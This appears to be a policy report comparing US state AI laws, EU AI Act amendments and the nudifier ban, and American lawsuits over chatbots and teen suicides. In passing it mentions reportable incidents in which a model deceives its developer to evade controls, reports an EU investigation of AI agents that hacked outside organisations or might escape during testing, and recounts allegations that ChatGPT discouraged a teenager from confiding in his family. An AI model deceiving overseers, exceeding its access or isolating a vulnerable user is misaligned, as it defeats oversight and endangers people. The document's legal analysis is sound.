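| Who is covered | Users of any size, and developers, of software that influences important decisions | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers, with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Harm that matters | An unfavourable decision about one person | Mainly a catastrophic risk: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Modelled on California's definition |
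| Reporting deadline | 30 days, to the person affected | 15 days, to the state; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, to the state |
| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation, usually after 60 days to fix it | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Independent audits | None | None | None |
| Start date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

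Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that the governor signed in July 2026, also starts on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits begin only in 2028. New York has already opened registration for the companies its law covers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

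Reportable incidents in California can be smaller than the catastrophe in the table. A single death or injury is enough if it results from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) or from the developer losing control of the model. A developer must also report when a model, outside a test, deceives the developer to evade its controls in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Ordinary discrimination and errors are not reportable, however many cases there are.

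### Four thousand rejected tenants

A hypothetical company sells landlords software that scores rental applicants using court records and credit data. After an update, the software matches court records by name alone, so it counts strangers' evictions against applicants who share their names. Over three months, 900 Colorado landlords turn away 4,000 people who should have passed. The errors affect Hispanic and Asian applicants most, because surnames in those groups are less varied.

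If the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189 by then, each landlord must tell the applicants it rejected that a score played a part in the decision. An applicant who follows the instructions can learn the product's name, find and correct the eviction wrongly listed under her name, and ask for a person to review the decision. This could get her a home if the landlord has another vacancy.

The law does not make the wrongful rejection a violation. If all 900 landlords send proper notices and offer reviews, they have complied, and so has the vendor if it documented its product and told them about the update. If none sends a notice, the theoretical maximum penalty is 4,000 times $20,000, or $80 million, but the money would go to the state. To get compensation, an applicant would have to use older laws, such as the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people sue over careless background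 reports, or the laws against housing discrimination.

The new law also doesn't require anyone to report the pattern to the state. Each landlord sees only four or five rejections, which look normal. The vendor could see all 4,000, and under the 2024 Act it would have had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering the discrimination. The new law relies on the attorney general's part-time employee noticing that separate complaints have something in common.

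The frontier laws would not help these applicants. A company that scores tenants is very unlikely to have trained a model with 10^26 operations. If it had built its product on a frontier developer's model, the laws would cover the developer but not the event. Nobody died, and the developer did not lose control of anything. If each family lost $5,000 in fees and temporary housing, the $20 million total would be a fiftieth of California's threshold, and it would not be property damage. An Illinois auditor would have no reason to look at rental applications.

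Colorado does not require a company to tell the state if it discovers that it has wrongly kept 4,000 people out of their homes. Legislators did not write the frontier laws for cases like this, but New York does require a company that loses control of a model to report the loss within 72 hours.

### Did the frontier laws displace Colorado's?

The dates make it unlikely that work on frontier laws directly displaced work on automated decisions. Colorado passed its Act more than a year before any state had a frontier law, and the objections began at once. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill on high-risk AI in March 2025, six months before Newsom signed SB 53. Colorado has no frontier law that could have taken up its legislators' time. They spent two years arguing about automated decisions, and in 2026 also passed a law on chatbots.

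The frontier laws also met opposition. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, partly because it did not consider whether a system was used in risky settings or for critical decisions. That objection favored rules based on how AI is used over rules based on the model itself. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 53, while the AI company Anthropic endorsed it. In New York, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

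Some companies accepted frontier rules more readily because those laws apply to a small number of very rich developers, several of which already published safety frameworks. SB 24-205 had far more opponents because it would have cost far more companies money. It would have applied to employers, banks, landlords and hospitals throughout Colorado, and required them to prevent a harm that few knew how to measure. This explanation is simpler than the claim that industry welcomed rules about distant dangers to avoid rules about present ones, and that claim does not fit the evidence.

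Federal pressure on the states matters more, and its first target was Colorado's law, which addresses present harms. President Trump's order of December 2025 set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the administration published a framework for national legislation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes the Colorado case as the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law under the order, and attributes the effort to replace the Act partly to pressure from the administration.

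The administration complained that Colorado's Act forced companies to discriminate. That complaint continues its campaign against disparate impact and has nothing to do with superintelligence. Robbie Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) that a federal proposal on state AI laws still named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination in July, two months after the repeal. Laws about models are being challenged too. xAI has also sued California over a law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that this case has reached a federal appeals court.

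### California regulated both

California is a better test than Colorado, because one legislature and one governor dealt with both kinds of risk. The state approved privacy regulations on automated decisions on 23 September 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. On 1 October, civil-rights regulations took effect that apply the state's employment-discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years.

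Businesses must comply with California's privacy regulations on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's law takes effect. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan compares the two in *A view from DC* (2026). California's regulations cover fewer companies, generally those with revenue above about $28 million or data on at least 100,000 consumers or households. They also apply only where software substantially replaces human judgement. They do not apply if a manager understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently.

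People whom the regulations do cover get more protection than they would in Colorado. They can learn the specific output about them and how the business used it, and the business must let them either opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. This last requirement does not apply to tools that only assess how well someone would do a job or a course, provided the tools work and do not unlawfully discriminate. A job applicant may therefore have no right to opt out of hiring software.

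One decision in that period does look like displacement. On 13 October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have restricted the use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. A critic could say that he had dealt with AI by regulating a few frontier developers and then let employers off. In his veto message, however, Newsom wrote that the bill was too broad and that the state should first see how the new privacy regulations worked. He was therefore citing other rules on present harms, not SB 53, as a reason to wait.

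The legislature tried again, and on 30 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. CalChamber, which had opposed the frontier law a year earlier, also led the opposition to SB 947, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

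*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the other laws Newsom signed that season. Employers must disclose when AI causes a mass layoff and may not put surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms. Developers of clinical software must take reasonable steps against bias. AB 1864 requires gene synthesis companies to check their customers and orders, as a precaution against engineered diseases. Other laws cover companion chatbots for minors and recognised AI auditors (SB 813 and AB 1405).

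Most of these laws leave enforcement to public bodies. WilmerHale found that only the law on chatbots for minors gives injured people a new right to sue, so a worker dismissed by software will depend on a state agency to enforce SB 947. Colorado also leaves enforcement to public bodies, and its legislators were also reluctant to restrict the government's own systems. In 2026 they shelved all three bills that would have limited police access to identifying data, including one on location records from licence-plate readers, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*.

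## The EU AI Act: delayed rules for high-risk uses and a quick ban on "nudifier" apps

American states passed separate laws for automated decisions and for frontier models. The European Union put both kinds of rule into one statute, the AI Act of 2024, so when preparations ran late, the same legislators had to choose which rules to keep on schedule. In the summer of 2026 they postponed until December 2027 the main duties for software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, but kept the rules for the most powerful models on schedule. This looks more like crowding out than anything that happened in Colorado. Yet the law that postponed those duties also addressed a harm that is clearly present, by banning "nudifiers", AI tools that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude ones.

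### Two tracks in one law

The use-based track sorts AI systems by purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and reading employees' emotions. The second level, "high-risk", carries the heaviest duties and includes systems used for sorting CVs, scoring borrowers, marking exams and some police work. Systems at the third level, such as chatbots, must disclose that they are AI. Most software is at the lowest level and has no new duties.

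A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer or bank that uses the system must put competent staff in charge of it and tell people when it is used to help make decisions about them.

The model-based track covers general-purpose (or foundation) models. Every developer must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

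The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the rules on models. National authorities enforce most of the rules on uses, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. For a bank's credit-scoring software, the national authority is usually the financial supervisor.

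The AI Office also oversees AI inside very large online platforms and systems that a company builds on its own model. If OpenAI built a CV screener on its own model, the AI Office would be responsible for it, but if a Dutch company built one on the same model, a Dutch authority would be responsible.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amendments are Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). They went from proposal to law in eight months, which is fast for the EU.

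| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin, and governments are due to have named their national authorities |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes delaying the high-risk duties |
| January 2026 | The Commission opens an investigation of X over Grok's images |
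| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council agree on the amendments |
| 16 and 29 June 2026 | Parliament, then the Council, give final approval |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers over models, and most disclosure rules begin. High-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit were due to start the same day |
| 2 December 2026 | The nudifier ban applies |
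| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses such as hiring, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

The postponement also permanently exempts more software, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin do not have to meet them unless their design changes significantly. A company that first sells a credit-scoring product in November 2027 can keep selling the same product to more banks for years without meeting the high-risk duties. The original Act had a similar exemption with a cut-off in August 2026, so the delay exempts another sixteen months of new products. Vendors that often retrain their software may lose the exemption, depending on which updates count as significant, and this risk gives other vendors a reason to leave a flawed product unchanged.

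A private bank with an old scoring system has no deadline to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age, and developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

### A loan refused in December 2026

Suppose a Spanish lender refuses a woman a €10,000 loan because a scoring company's software rates her a poor risk. The AI Act gives her little help for now. It includes a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, and legislators did not explicitly postpone that article. But they postponed the article that defines which systems are high-risk, and the exemption for existing products may protect the lender too. The lender could argue that she has no right to an explanation yet, and it would probably win.

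The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives her more help. Article 22 restricts when software alone can make decisions that seriously affect someone. A lender may still let software decide if, for example, this is necessary for a contract, but then she can give her side, contest the result and demand that a person step in.

Lenders could once argue that Article 22 did not apply because an employee had technically sent the refusal. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice largely ruled out this argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must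 show the material to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much to disclose. The woman can also complain to the Spanish data-protection authority, or sue for compensation if a breach of the GDPR harmed her.

A newer EU directive on consumer credit, which governments had to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further. Where national law has implemented it, she can ask for an explanation and a human review whenever her assessment involved automated processing, even if an employee made the final decision. She is therefore better protected than someone rejected by a hiring tool, who has no equivalent directive to rely on.

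She could not easily use these rights to find out whether the software is biased, because the GDPR entitles her to information about her own case, and detecting bias requires comparing many cases. The postponed duties would have required the vendor to check for bias before selling the product. The AI Act also lets equality bodies obtain the documents that companies produce under it, but the vendor does not have to produce the relevant ones until December 2027.

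### Missing standards and the argument over delay

According to the preamble to the amendments, the high-risk rules were delayed because technical standards were late, many governments had not set up their authorities, and complying was proving more expensive than expected.

The standards matter because the Act's wording is general. For instance, it requires training data to be "sufficiently representative", but a company testing credit software needs to know which groups to compare and how large a gap is acceptable. The standards are supposed to answer such questions, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the duties they cover. Without them, the company has to decide for itself what the Act requires and pay lawyers to defend an interpretation that may be wrong.

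Officials also missed deadlines. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk under the Act. It published only a draft, on 19 May, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Governments had until August 2025 to notify the Commission of a national contact point for enforcement. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 (2026) cites in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

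This is a good argument for some delay. A duty that companies cannot interpret and no authority enforces would have done little for borrowers, just as New York City's hiring law did little for job applicants. The argument is also a little circular, because the Commission and the governments missed their own deadlines and then cited the results as grounds for postponing everyone else's.

The amendments were also part of an effort to make Europe more competitive, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ten such "Omnibus" packages, covering areas including farming, chemicals, defence and sustainability. Parliament approved the AI amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

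Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns for financial regulation in the public interest, called the approach "deregulate to accelerate". He told Euronews (2025) that a biased model could deny someone a loan, or raise their insurance premium based on predicted health, "without their knowledge or consent". His warning was partly too strong. The GDPR already requires companies to disclose fully automated decisions. Norwood was also commenting on a wider package of proposals, and the AI amendments that became law allow the use of sensitive data such as health records only to find and correct bias. But he was right about bias, because the delay postpones the vendor's duty to look for it. That duty is close to the accountability for deployed AI that AlgorithmWatch wants.

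In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. This seems right, because a bank does not need a technical standard to tell a customer that software helped to assess her. Legislators postponed that duty along with the rest.

The Commission had proposed letting the high-risk duties begin before December 2027 if the standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which the Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists first among the law's key elements. Fixed dates make planning easier for companies, but borrowers will have to wait until December 2027 for the duties to apply, even if the standards are ready in the spring.

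Other critics, such as Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argue that the Act still overregulates high-risk systems. Raposo calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because Brussels only postponed the rules. A company selling hiring software will indeed face much the same duties in 2027 as it would have in 2026, and if those duties are excessive, a later start does not fix them. But "cosmetic" understates the benefit to a company that gets its product onto the market before the new cut-off, because it may never have to meet those duties.

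### Grok and the nudifier ban

While legislators were considering the delay, a different harm became international news. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began using public replies to ask Grok, xAI's chatbot on the site, to alter photographs of women, for instance by putting them in bikinis. Grok posted the results in the same threads, where the women and their friends could see them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

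Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same a day later. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January. The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (see also Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Ireland's data-protection authority began an inquiry under the GDPR on 17 February. X had meanwhile restricted the feature.

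The AI Act played almost no part in this, because it did not yet prohibit such images. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not mention them either. Parliament and the Council added a ban during the negotiations. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* says the ban came in the wake of the Grok scandal. In PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the ban a key part of Parliament's mandate.

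The ban covers realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depict the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell or release a system made to produce such material. It also may not release a general image generator that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use to make such material, unless the company has taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Users break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

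The second rule for companies matters most for a product like Grok, because xAI could say it never intended the chatbot as a nudifier. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. In Grok's case, the AI Office would impose the fine, and the money would go to the EU budget. A woman whose picture someone had altered would have to seek compensation under national law.

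The ban also might not cover her picture. Its preamble excludes realistic images of partial nudity in which no intimate parts show. A fake photograph of a woman in a bikini would therefore usually be outside the ban, although requests for such pictures were a large part of the scandal. Regulators would have to rely on other laws, as they did in January.

### Why this harm got a quick response

A woman could prove with a screenshot what Grok had done to her, whereas a borrower rejected by a biased model sees only a refusal, which looks the same as a fair one. That difference can be only part of why the EU acted faster on nudifier apps than on high-risk uses, because earlier victims were visible too. An app called DeepNude became notorious in 2019, and in 2023 more than twenty girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had circulated fake nude pictures of them. EU legislators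 were still negotiating the AI Act when the Almendralejo case emerged, but they did not add a ban.

Unlike in those cases, the company behind Grok was famous and already had to answer to regulators. X is subject to the Digital Services Act's strictest duties, and Commission staff had spent years investigating it. Officials could open a case without waiting for a new law, a technical standard or 27 new authorities. By contrast, thousands of banks and employers use scoring software from many vendors, and a regulator has to find a biased product before it can investigate it.

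The ban also faced little organised opposition. Most companies lose nothing if nudifiers disappear, while the high-risk duties would impose costs on firms across the economy, as Colorado's repealed law would have.

The ban was also included in a bill that legislators needed to pass before 2 August 2026 to stop the high-risk duties from starting on the original date. Any provision in the bill that both institutions supported could become law on the same timetable, while a separate bill on nudifiers might well have taken years. The rush to postpone protections for borrowers and job applicants therefore probably helped victims of nudifiers get protection sooner.

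### Did superintelligence decide the timetable?

The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and, in extreme cases, take a model off the market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks its powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the office could recall models, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

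Enforcement has started gently, though. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the preferred first step. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, but that it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

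Worry about very advanced AI influenced the content of the model rules. The code of practice that most large developers follow lists loss of control among the systemic risks they must assess. But this does not show that the worry decided the dates. Under the original plan, the AI Office's powers and the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit would have started on the same day, so in 2024 legislators did not put one ahead of the other. By 2026 only the model rules were ready. They apply to a fairly small number of developers, one office enforces them, and the code of practice had been in use for a year. The high-risk duties needed standards that committees had not finished and authorities that many governments had not set up.

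Most of the disclosure rules for chatbots, which protect ordinary users from being misled today, began on time in August 2026, and the nudifier ban followed four months later. Neither depended on the missing standards. Legislators delayed the high-risk duties, which did depend on them, by sixteen months for uses such as hiring and credit, and by twelve months for AI built into regulated products. The missing standards therefore seem a better explanation for the delay than a preference for tackling distant dangers, which should have delayed the disclosure rules as well.

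It remains plausible that work on general-purpose models took staff away from the guidelines on high-risk systems. The Commission was late with those guidelines, and the AI Office had spent much of 2025 on general-purpose models. The unit that evaluates those models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If managers moved lawyers from the guidelines to the model rules, borrowers and job applicants may have waited somewhat longer for protection. Staffing records could show whether this happened. But even if the guidelines had been on time, the standards would have been unfinished and most governments would have lacked a contact point.

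Readiness therefore explains most of why the two tracks separated, but not why legislators also postponed simple duties, such as telling a borrower that software had helped to assess her, or why they chose a date that cannot be brought forward if the standards arrive early. The campaign to cut costs for business better explains those choices.

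## Chatbots, suicide and the courts

Parents who unlock a dead child's phone may find months of conversation with a chatbot, recorded word for word, whereas rejected borrowers have little evidence to show a court. Families in the United States have based lawsuits on these transcripts, and the lawsuits drew public attention to the problem before any American regulator did.

### The Garcia and Raine cases

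Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had heavily used Character.AI, an app for talking to companion chatbots, most of them designed by other users. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She alleged that his death resulted from extensive and deeply intimate exchanges with the bots, as Harrison Dupré recounts in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). She also said that the company had made the bots seem human and offered them to children without adequate safeguards. Google was a defendant partly because it had rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal in 2024. Character.AI denied the claims and announced new safety features. Google said it had never had a role in designing or running the app.

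Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August that year, claiming wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability. They said that Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and come to treat it as a confidant, and that its replies discouraged him from telling his family how he felt. They also said that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged hundreds of messages but nobody had intervened. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm.

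In its court response that November, OpenAI denied causing the death and said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had shown signs of serious risk long before he used the product and had broken the company's terms of use, which required parental consent for minors and banned using ChatGPT for self-harm. The argument about the terms is weak because OpenAI was not checking users' ages at the time. Its claim about earlier risk is much stronger, and a jury would have to consider it.

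### Who could have stepped in

When the two boys died, no American agency had the job of checking a companion chatbot before children used it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry, and state attorneys general have similar powers. The FTC also enforces a children's privacy law, but it covers only children under 13. The Food and Drug Administration regulates software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment. Character.AI sold entertainment and OpenAI sold a general assistant, so neither needed the agency's approval.

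The laws on frontier models would have helped little even if they had been in force, because a death after months of ordinary conversation would probably not be a reportable incident under California's SB 53.

The companies had no duty to tell a public body about a death or about the conversations their systems had flagged. The FTC had the legal power to ask for this information, but it first had to know of a possible problem. Courts could apply ordinary negligence law from the day the apps were released, but only if someone sued.

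### Is a chatbot a product?

To win a negligence claim, a family has to show that the company was careless. Under strict products liability, it has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, however careful the maker was. Families therefore have good reason to argue that a chatbot is a product.

Courts developed product liability law for objects such as cars and ladders, and have been reluctant to extend it to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had become seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the law covered the book as a physical object but not its contents.

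Judge Anne Conway, who heard Garcia's case in a federal court in Florida, made a similar distinction in May 2025. She held that Character.AI was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia could therefore pursue claims about defects such as the lack of age checks. Conway also let claims against Google proceed and dismissed one claim, for intentionally inflicting emotional distress. The decision came at an early stage, when a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, and it does not bind the California courts hearing the cases against OpenAI.

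Conway's line between design and ideas is easy to apply to an age check but much harder to apply to a chatbot's replies. Developers train a model to be warm, agree with people and keep a conversation going. Those traits are design choices, but they reach the user only as words. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. This test avoids some of the difficulty, because a jury could apply it without deciding where the design ends and the ideas begin. But ordinary customers may not have settled expectations of such a new product.

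### Is its output protected speech?

Character.AI asked Conway to dismiss the case under the First Amendment, which limits the power of government, including courts, to punish speech. American courts have relied on it to reject claims that songs, films or games led to a suicide. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court dismissed a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's death. Character.AI argued that its users had the same right to receive a chatbot's words as to hear a record.

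Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She left the question open, and the case settled before any higher court reviewed it.

Both sides have reasonable arguments. Unlike a song, a chatbot's reply has no human author who intends to say something. But people use chatbots to learn about politics, religion and medicine, and a state that could punish any answer it disliked would have a powerful tool of censorship. Osbourne recorded one song for everyone and could not know who was listening, while a chatbot composes each reply for one person, who may just have described wanting to die. Even if the law protected a chatbot's words, that would not excuse every failure to act. A company could alert a parent or end a conversation without the law telling it which opinions a chatbot may express.

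Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, fits chatbots badly because the company's own model writes the replies. Character.AI could point out, though, that users wrote the descriptions of many of its characters.

### Proving causation

Older American cases often treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal link between a defendant's wrong and the death. Courts now allow more exceptions, especially where the death was foreseeable. In California, a family generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not be the only cause.

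Transcripts can help both sides in a lawsuit. They can show that a chatbot encouraged secrecy and that it gave the user a crisis line number the same evening. They can also show that the user was in despair before the first conversation, but they cannot show what the user would have done without the chatbot.

Plaintiffs can make the question easier to answer by naming a safer design. Suppose a company had tested a version that ended conversations about suicide and alerted a parent. The jury would then decide whether an alert on a particular date would probably have led the parents to act in time. The answer is still uncertain, but juries make similar judgements about missed diagnoses. Naming a safer design also makes the company's internal documents important, because they may show that staff proposed it and what happened to the proposal.

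### How a lawsuit works as oversight

In an American civil case, once a family's lawsuit survives the first attempts to dismiss it, their lawyers can demand emails, test results and records of design decisions, and question executives under oath. This process, called discovery, can show what the company knew and when. New York City's hiring law gives rejected job applicants no such access. If the family wins, damages compensate them and give other companies a reason to be careful. Insurers and investors also take notice before any verdict.

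Companies changed their products while the suits were pending. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post listing improvements it hoped to make to its safeguards, such as easier access to emergency services. It acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and about a month later it introduced parental controls. In late 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its bots. The company described this step as "more conservative than our peers", according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Regulators, legislators and journalists were also pressing the companies by then, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone, but the timing of OpenAI's post strongly suggests that the Raines' case prompted it.

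Garcia's case ended without a trial. Court filings in January 2026 showed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. (Harrison Dupré dates her settlement to 2025.) Garcia was entitled to accept, and a trial would have been painful and risky. But no trial showed the public what the companies' documents contained, and because the terms are secret, the next family cannot use the amount as a guide.

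The Raines' case is still going. On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that it and about a dozen similar cases be handled together in San Francisco. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives the number as 13, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) gives it as 12. According to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, the cases come from several California counties and concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT when Adam used it. Not all the plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for a suicide. Some say it reinforced delusions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

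By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated cases, including one from a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son had died (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The families are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. Separately, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in June over her daughter's death (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026), and in November the parents of a 13-year-old sued Google over its Gemini chatbot (Euronews, *Parents sue Google after 13-year-old allegedly used AI to plan suicide*, 2026).

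### Delay, money and missing plaintiffs

Coordination saves the courts from deciding the same dispute over documents 33 times, but it can delay the older cases. Murphy's order froze them until a trial judge took over. More than a year and a half has passed since Adam died. ChatGPT's users have since moved to newer models, so a verdict about GPT-4o would still compensate his parents but would come too late to protect anyone from that model.

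Which harms reach a court also depends on money. Lawyers in these cases usually take a share of any award, so they need a case that could bring in enough to cover years of work and expert witnesses. A lawsuit over a death with a long chat transcript may qualify, but one over a teenager who became withdrawn and failed a year of school probably would not, even if far more teenagers were in that position.

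Some families will never know they have a case. They may be unable to unlock the phone, or the chats may be gone. A coroner has no particular reason to check whether the person used a chatbot. The cases that reach court are therefore a poor sample of all cases of harm, and probably over-represent those with clear records and parents who knew where to look.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, saying that possible liabilities from litigation had contributed to its troubles. Those liabilities were probably not the main cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing reporting by 404 Media, says that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million.

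The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. A buyer could then run the app without taking on the company's old debts, and anyone with an unpaid claim would have to seek payment from the proceeds, alongside the other creditors. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the app with a bid of over $32 million, and that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence and other assets. The two sales, which a judge is due to consider on 7 and 8 December, total about $52 million, a fiftieth of the value of Google's 2024 deal. A family that sued today could still pursue Google, but the threat of damages does little to restrain a start-up that is already running out of money.

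Attorneys general can fill some of these gaps because they can sue without being hired by a bereaved family. On 14 October 2026, eight of them, from states including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of their accusations echo earlier ones against Meta over teenagers and social media. In the bankruptcy, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of Character.AI's user data. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the data included children's chats. Two days after that report, the company said that no accounts belonging to under-18s would go to the buyer. The objection probably contributed to that decision, and if so, it protected more children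 in a few weeks than a private suit could have in years.

### The FTC inquiry and the new chatbot laws

The FTC opened an inquiry in September 2025, about two weeks after the Raines sued. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children, and how they make money from them. The companies have to answer, but the FTC used a power meant for studying an industry, which leads to a report. It would have to open a separate case to penalize anyone.

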